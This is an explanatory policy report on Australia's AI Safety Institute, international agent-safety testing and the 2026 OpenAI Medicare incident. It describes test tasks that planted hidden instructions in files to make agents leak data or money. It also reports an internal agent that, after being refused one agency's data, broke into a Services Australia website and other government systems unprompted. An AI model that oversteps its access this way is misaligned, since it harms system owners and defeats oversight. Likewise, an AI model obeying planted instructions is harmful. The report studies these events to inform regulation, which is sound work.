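In the leaks and fraud strand, the testers gave each agent simulated tools, such as an email account. Some tasks were openly harmful, like finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were risky because of a specific detail, such as having to email a document to someone who shared a name with another contact.

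The larger model passed an average of about 46% of its tasks and the smaller one about 23%. These rates measure more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Lack of skill could also make an agent look safe. Canada's reviewers found that the agents resisted some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and attributed this to the agents being worse at following instructions in Farsi. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. A government that read only the pass rates could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agents were safer in Farsi.

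Australia again reviewed the Mandarin results and helped check the English ones. When a user asked for help with fraud, the larger model behaved safely in 38% of the Mandarin tasks, compared with 56% in English. In tasks with hidden instructions to leak information, it passed 56% in Mandarin and 84% in English.

Australia had a more technical role in the hacking strand, running tests alongside the British institute and the EU's AI Office. The agents had to break into practice systems and find a hidden string of text. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in about 68% of attempts at easier challenges, but only about 11% of attempts at challenges designed for professionals.

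The testers then changed one setting at a time to see how much the results depended on it. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. One model tended to stop early, and the other often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Faults in the tests probably caused some of the agents' failures. Seah and colleagues found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or services that were down, in 40% of one model's failed attempts at the easier challenges and 13% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. The testers warned that such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

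It is hard to tell which Australian organisation did what in this exercise, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the same five organisations as before and the report lists the participants without their employers.

### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, as the UK Government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are still Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

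The British government said the network's new name reflected its priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the name no longer included "safety". Australia had announced its own AI Safety Institute two weeks before.

Measurement is a narrower aim than safety, so governments that disagree about regulation can still work together on it. Scientists can measure how well a model finds flaws in software without deciding whether anyone should release the model. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed that evaluations need clear objectives and should consider different languages and cultures. The members left open whether an evaluator should start with a theory of how the ability being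 tested could cause harm.

The new name partly reflected work the members were already doing, since the 2025 exercises were mainly about testing methods. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as they completed their first best-practice guide, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They plan to turn to agents next.

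Membership brings no binding duties. CSIS describes the Seoul statement as the network's founding document, and the statement does not require members to run tests, share results or warn each other about dangerous models. At the launch, the members said only that the network was "intended to catalyze" a new phase of cooperation.

### The scientific report and the agreement with Britain

Australia also contributes to the International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Australia's AI Safety Institute says more than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu of Data61 as Australia's member of the panel for the second edition. The Gradient Institute, Harmony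 Intelligence, Good Ancestors and Old Ways New also contributed.

The report gives a small country a summary of research that the country could not easily produce alone. But it makes no policy recommendations, and it says progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. A minister deciding how to respond to a model released last week needs something more specific.

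On 25 May 2026, Andrew Charlton and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, were due to sign a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' institutes in Canberra. The institutes will share information about frontier AI, including its use in cyberattacks, and may exchange staff, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Tim Ayres said the agreement would help them "identify risks early", according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*.

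The staff exchanges may be the most useful part. An Australian who worked at the British institute would learn which results to trust and whom to call about them. In its announcement, however, Britain did not promise Australia access to unreleased models or to everything the British institute learns from developers.

### Relying on other countries' tests

Sharing the work makes sense for a country of Australia's size. The languages exercise produced up to 14,000 answers for people to check, and few governments have staff who can read Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, including some about mobile payments, that an Australian tester might not have thought of. Australian agencies already use their partners' results. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate cited the British test of Mythos.

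The main worry is that partners change their priorities. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has since linked its work in the network to promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. Australia could not assume that the centre would make it a priority to check whether an American company's safeguards were good enough, or that it would publish an unwelcome answer, though its tests of Chinese models might still be excellent.

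The United States remains in the network, and its centre hosted the San Diego meeting where members discussed best practice. But it is not listed as a participant in either of the joint exercises, even though American companies build many of the leading models. Testers in the hacking strand did use software published by the American centre. Australia can keep using a partner's published methods if that partner loses interest in safety, but it can't make the partner warn it about new models.

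Other countries' tests may also fit Australia poorly. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a request for the text of *The Waste Land* was no longer a test of copyright in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. The poem is still protected in Australia, so the same answer could be acceptable in Canada but not in Australia.

Australia can therefore rely on its partners for much of the testing, but it needs enough skill to judge their results. Someone who has never run a hacking test is unlikely to ask whether the practice computers were working. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform. A British result may be enough to decide whether to warn Australian hospitals about a new model, but a regulator that wants to know how a chatbot treats Australian teenagers will probably need a test done in Australia.

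### Verifying AI agreements

Australia might also help its partners by specialising in checking whether countries keep international agreements on AI, as the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed in September 2026. If governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train new models, each would suspect the others of cheating. Inspectors from a country with frontier developers might go easy on their own companies or steal secrets from rival ones. Australia has no frontier developers to protect and would have little use for the secrets.

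The precedent is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which Australia took directly to the UN General Assembly in 1996 when negotiators could not reach consensus. The Assembly adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and has an office in Canberra that works on nuclear and chemical verification. The Lowy Institute article proposed that this office and the AI Safety Institute plan a research program together. They could start by studying whether patterns of electricity use in Australia's 160 data centres reveal that a company is training a model.

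The nuclear treaty has still not entered into force, which makes it a less encouraging example. The United States and China are among the countries that have yet to ratify it. Its monitoring stations work anyway, which suggests that it can be worth building ways to verify compliance before governments agree on the rules.

Australia's alliance with the United States is a bigger problem. According to the article, China was unlikely to see Australia as neutral, but Australia could still contribute to an international body. That seems right for research, since Chinese scientists could check a published method for themselves. China seems less likely to let Australian inspectors into its data centres.

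The institute would also need new skills and a wider mandate, because verification means finding out whether someone is secretly training another model, not testing what a known one can do. The article described the institute as "plugged into frontier labs" and said Anthropic had committed to joint evaluations, but the company's memorandum with the government contains no such commitment. A modest research program on electricity use would not depend on Anthropic's cooperation, though it would need data-centre operators to share their records.

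## The OpenAI incident of 2026 and the proposed AI safety regulator

The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident from OpenAI, not from the institute or its partners abroad. OpenAI reported it nearly three months late, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

### What happened between June and October

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released the documents in November at a senator's request.

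In June, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public products. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

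The agent retrieved both public and unpublished data. OpenAI later told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or login details. It had also found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. ABC News reported in November that the information the agent took was by then public.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the breach as significant because most Australians deal with Medicare. That helps explain the public alarm, but the damage depended on what the agent took, and Albanese called the direct effects "minor".

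The agent's behaviour was more worrying than the loss of data. When the agent couldn't access one agency's data, it broke into another agency's website, although nobody had told it to. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other government systems in June. OpenAI later notified the government about a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

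OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". OpenAI had used AI to help write the five-paragraph email, according to reports collected by Bot Mutiny.

Services Australia's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Information Age reported that, in the meantime, government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

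Albanese told the public about the incident on 23 September. OpenAI published an apology on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

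### The Rapid Review

The government commissioned a review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it, and five other bodies took part: Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Office of AI and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. These agencies knew the facts, and the institute could help explain why an agent might behave as this one did. But several had handled the incident, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

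PM&C's review was nevertheless fairly critical of the government. It found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyberattacks but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". It also found that OpenAI had dealt constructively with officials after the first email, but that the timing and method of the disclosure were inadequate.

The agencies' technical staff did much of what those procedures required. Someone had reported a weakness in a website, and they checked it and started to fix it. A weakness reported by a helpful outsider is routine, but an AI system breaking into a government website on its own initiative matters to ministers, even if the weakness is the same. PM&C concluded that officials across the government had not considered the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure how novel it was. It wanted technical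 agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). PM&C approved of the basic approach, but it also told agencies to replace old technology, put fewer systems on the internet and use AI more for defence. In October, before Marles spoke, the government took several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

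The government released only the 18 recommendations on 10 November. Albanese suggested that the rest was withheld for national security reasons, but PM&C has since published the full report. Until it did, ministers could describe the findings without anyone outside the government being able to check them.

### Considering and exploring

The government accepted every recommendation, but for several of the most important ones, it agreed only to consider the issue.

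Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports would cover cyber incidents caused by AI agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning that a system acts against its developer's intentions. Albanese acted on this recommendation the same day by announcing that companies would have to notify the government of incidents. He has not said how quickly they would have to do so.

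Recommendation 4 is that the government explore ways to encourage prompt reporting of incidents, including near misses. One option is to protect developers and others who disclose incidents, as Australia's "limited use" rules do for cyberattacks. Under those rules, a company that has been hacked can tell the government's cyber agencies what happened, and the agencies generally can't pass the details to a regulator to use against it. The aim is to get victims to ask for help quickly rather than delay over legal concerns.

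The same arrangement may not suit AI developers. The limited use rules mostly protect victims, but in June OpenAI's agent was the intruder and Services Australia was the victim. A broad protection could let a company escape a penalty for carelessness by reporting it. A narrower one might cover near misses and prompt reports but not late reports, so that a company would risk more by waiting a month than by reporting immediately.

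Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consider options for criminal law reform with the federal police and other agencies. The options include criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence of failure to prevent harm. A company could commit that offence if it is responsible for developing a model that does something harmful and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

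The new offence would address the difficulty of prosecuting a break-in by an AI agent. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data applies to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person in law, and if nobody at OpenAI meant it to break in, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

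Australia adopted a similar solution for foreign bribery in 2024. A company can now be guilty if somebody working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a director approved the bribe.

How much the AI version achieved would depend on the meaning of "harm" and "reasonable". The June incident might not count as harm, because the agent apparently took no personal information and the prime minister described the consequences as minor. Companies and courts have decades of experience with controls on bribery but little with controls on AI agents, so early cases about what is reasonable would probably depend on what other developers were doing at the time. A careless company might then look reasonable if the others were careless too.

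### The AI Standards and the six duties

The AI Standards that Albanese announced in July 2026 were mostly about data centres' use of power and water and about protecting Australian artists. In November he added safety duties for frontier AI companies, which the government plans to put into the same legislation. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six. Companies would have to:

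- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce the serious risks of their models
- notify the government quickly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish frameworks for safety and security
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

Albanese said the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, Xinhua reported. That would presumably include OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT to Australians. But the June incident happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating models internally, and an agent run by a company that sells nothing in Australia could also reach an Australian website during such work. If "operating in Australia" means having customers there, the law would not cover that company.

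The government has described frontier AI but has not announced a legal test for it. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply, but it would need regular updates and could miss a smaller model that is very good at hacking. A test based on abilities would catch that model, but someone would have to measure its abilities before knowing whether the law applied.

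The regulator would be able to enforce "significant penalties". ABC News reported that these would be financial and that the government had yet to give details. In Australia, courts rather than regulators usually impose large civil penalties, so the regulator would probably have to sue. It is not yet clear whether it could also stop a company from releasing a model. That power would matter for a model that can break into hospital networks but has not yet harmed anyone, because a fine for poor risk management might come too late, and the company could treat it as a cost of doing business.

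California passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of discovering them. The EU also requires incident reports about the most capable general-purpose models. Albanese was therefore generous in calling Australia a "first-mover", but Australia could go further than California by making companies accept independent evaluation.

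The duties remain a proposal. As of 1 December, the government still planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Information Age. To pass it in the Senate, Labor will need votes from the Greens, who want broader rules, or from the Coalition or independents. The Coalition senators on the AI inquiry would accept an AI Act only as a last resort to fill a gap, and the June incident gives Labor a fairly good case that a gap exists. But the same legislation is also meant to cover copyright and data centres, and a dispute over either could delay the safety duties.

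### The six duties and the ten guardrails

Albanese used the word "guardrails" again in November, saying that countries "without guardrails or standards" had lost public support for AI, but his proposal is quite different from the mandatory guardrails of 2024.

| | Ten guardrails (2024) | Six duties (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
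| What triggers a duty | A high-risk use, or development of a general-purpose model | Being a frontier AI company, under a test not yet announced |
| Testing | Developers test before release, deployers monitor the system in use, and someone certifies that it complies | Companies allow independent evaluation |
| Transparency | Companies tell people when AI makes decisions about them, and try to label AI content | Companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the government |
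| Redress | People can complain about or contest a decision | None announced |
| Enforcement | Undecided: existing regulators or a new one | A new regulator, with financial penalties. Criminal offences under consideration |

Under the guardrails, the supermarket chain with the biased hiring tool would have had to tell applicants about the tool and hear their complaints, and the tool's developer would have had to test it for bias. Neither company has to do anything under the six duties. If the tool runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have safety and security duties for the model, but none would cover whether the tool rejects too many women.

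Most high-risk uses therefore remain under consumer, privacy, discrimination and workplace law, as they did under the National AI Plan. Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, reports that the ministers' July list of priorities also covered privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated decisions. The government was dealing with these through separate reforms, much as the Productivity Commission had recommended, and the November announcement did not change that.

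The guardrails would probably not have made OpenAI report what its agent did in June, so the six duties are not a weaker version of them. Under the 2024 proposal, deployers would have reported incidents to developers, and OpenAI, as the developer, already knew about this one. Proof of compliance was due before a system went on the market, and this agent was still inside the company. The guardrails included a duty to disclose the training of powerful models, so the government might have known that OpenAI was training one, but not that the model had got into a Medicare website.

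The new duties address that problem directly because they apply during development and require notice to the government. Rejected job applicants lose the most from the change, since they would have had a right to an explanation and a complaint process. A government worried about both problems could legislate for both, and the November proposal doesn't prevent it from returning to high-risk uses later.

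### How people reacted

According to So, OpenAI said it was studying the recommendations and would work with the government on the legislation. The company was in a weak position to object, having apologised six weeks earlier. It also has something to gain from helping, because unsettled details, such as the definition of an incident and the deadline for reporting one, will largely determine how burdensome the law is for it.

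Bot Mutiny reported that the AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He is right about fixed fines, but penalties based on turnover, which Australian consumer law already allows, would be harder to ignore.

The failure-to-prevent offence would not necessarily give Walsh what he wants. As PM&C described it, the offence applies to a company, which a court cannot imprison, so a conviction would mostly lead to another fine and damage to the company's reputation. Criminal penalties for serious breaches of the regulator's rules might reach individuals, but the recommendation does not specify this. An Australian court could also do little to an executive in San Francisco unless they travelled to Australia or were extradited.

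Several researchers at Monash University welcomed the proposal but wanted more. In the university's release, carried by the AIMN as *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, who works on the design of AI agents, points out that a breach is reported only after it has happened. In his view, the Medicare incident was first a failure of permissions and then one of reporting. The agent had a vague goal and no rule telling it to stop, so when it was blocked it looked for a way around.

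Arora proposes requiring companies to set out in writing what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. An agent denied access to a system would have to stop and report back. For powerful agents, the company would also have to explain in advance why the task needed an autonomous agent.

This fits the case well. The agent had already failed to get data from one agency before it broke into another's website, and a working stop rule would have halted it after that first failure. But Arora mostly describes agents that companies have deployed, and this one was internal, so the rule would have to apply to training and testing as well. A model might also ignore the rule, so a developer would need some control outside the model, such as cutting off its internet access. The proposed duty to maintain security controls at every stage could cover this if the government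 drafts it that way.

His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to make developers and deployers responsible for whatever their systems do. This is broader than the failure-to-prevent offence, under which a company that took reasonable steps would not be guilty. Under Webb's approach, a victim would not have to show that the company was careless, which is hard to do when all the evidence is on the company's computers. On the other hand, if careful companies paid as much as careless ones for the same accident, they would benefit from taking care only by having fewer accidents.

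Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the standards would improve security at a time when it was badly needed. But she thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI by attracting the computers that companies use to train models. She saw copyright licensing as the main obstacle.

This argument has some merit. PM&C similarly recommended encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage". A regulator can inspect a data centre in Sydney more easily than one in Texas. But investment also gives the companies leverage, because a government that has spent years attracting an investor may hesitate to penalise it. The word "only" is also too strong, since Australia regulates imported cars and medicines without making most of them, and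 a company that wants Australian customers has a reason to comply. Arabia's argument about copyright conflicts with the government's bill, which is supposed to protect Australian artists.

The bill's sixth duty, to respond to new standards and rules, could allow officials to add obligations without a vote in Parliament. Some of that flexibility is necessary, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, but Parliament could keep a right to disallow new rules, as it does with many regulations. Independent evaluation also gives the government detailed knowledge of models that are good at hacking. The institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which both carries out cyber operations and defends against them, so a developer might reasonably ask whether a flaw that the testers find will be fixed or kept for later use.

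### The institute beside the regulator

Information Age reported that, according to officials, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations of companies' models. Under this arrangement, the institute would stay in the industry department and become the regulator's technical arm. The government has not announced a merger or a decision on where the regulator will sit, who will lead it or how the two bodies will share information.

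The proposed law would address the institute's biggest problem, which is that it can test only what companies choose to offer. Its agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft do not guarantee access to a model before release. Under the new law, a company that refused an evaluation could face a penalty. But a company could still meet a requirement to "allow independent evaluation" by letting the institute test only the public version on the day of release. To be useful, the law would have to specify when the institute gets the model, for how long and in what form.

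The institute would also need more people. If five companies each released four frontier models a year, and each evaluation took four testers six weeks, the testing would take 480 weeks of work a year, or about 11 full-time testers. The institute can afford perhaps 35 people, and only one of its four teams tests models. It could just about manage, with little time left to repeat a doubtful test or study agents in groups. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the people who would test models and investigate incidents, "Where are those people in the plan?" The government had set the institute's budget a year before giving it this job.

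One argument for keeping the two bodies apart is that companies may be franker with testers who can't fine them. The institute could also continue its work on downstream harms and its exchanges with foreign institutes without turning every question into an investigation. But companies will know that the regulator depends on the institute's results, so they may become cautious with both. The government could limit this by deciding in advance which results go to the regulator. It should clearly include any serious danger found in a finished model, but it probably doesn't need to include early discussions about how to set up a test.

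A merged body would avoid the risk of a warning getting lost between two offices, which is roughly what happened in September. The Therapeutic Goods Administration already combines technical assessment and enforcement. A merger under an Act of Parliament would also move the testers out of a department that is trying to attract the companies they test. But merging would take time, and the institute is still hiring. Leaving the institute where it is for now seems reasonable, provided that the Act gives the regulator the right to see the institute's results and the institute the right to publish them.

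### What one incident shows about voluntary disclosure

OpenAI reported the break-in even though it had no clear legal duty to do so. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from the company's email, and without it the government might never have known. Defenders of voluntary disclosure can fairly cite this as support, though their case would be stronger if the email had arrived sooner.

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently did not notice the break-in for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling Australia. The news took the last nine days to pass through the Australian government.

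A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. Operators of critical infrastructure in Australia already have to report serious cyber incidents within 12 or 72 hours of becoming aware of them. If the 72-hour limit had applied to OpenAI, Services Australia would have had the email by 15 August, about 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the break-in, because the 72 hours would have begun only when OpenAI noticed it.

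Detection was the slowest part, and a badly designed law could make companies less likely to look for incidents. If a company's duty to report begins when it becomes aware of an incident, it can avoid the duty by not looking. Looking is also expensive. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. A law that punished OpenAI for what its search found, but left alone a competitor that never searched, would discourage companies from searching. The duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records of what agents do and to check those records regularly. The proposed security controls could include this, though the government has not specified it.

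One incident can't show how often companies stay silent. Australia knows about OpenAI's agents because OpenAI searched and emailed what it found. It is relying on Anthropic's word that a similar search found nothing in Australia. It can't distinguish companies that have not searched, or did not disclose the results, from companies with nothing to report. PM&C noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable incidents outside Australia, and it expected more. This suggests that the Medicare break-in was not an isolated event, but both companies came forward when governments and journalists were already asking questions.

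The incident is therefore better evidence about delay than about concealment. A leading company with a large security team and strong reasons to protect its reputation knew for a month that its agent had broken into a government website, then reported it to an inbox for the public. That alone seems to justify a legal deadline, since it would place very little burden on a well-run company.

It is up to the government to fix the last nine days of the delay, and it can do so without an Act of Parliament. It could give every developer one address for urgent reports, have someone read them at night and on weekends, and copy in the institute so that someone who understands AI agents sees the report on the first day.
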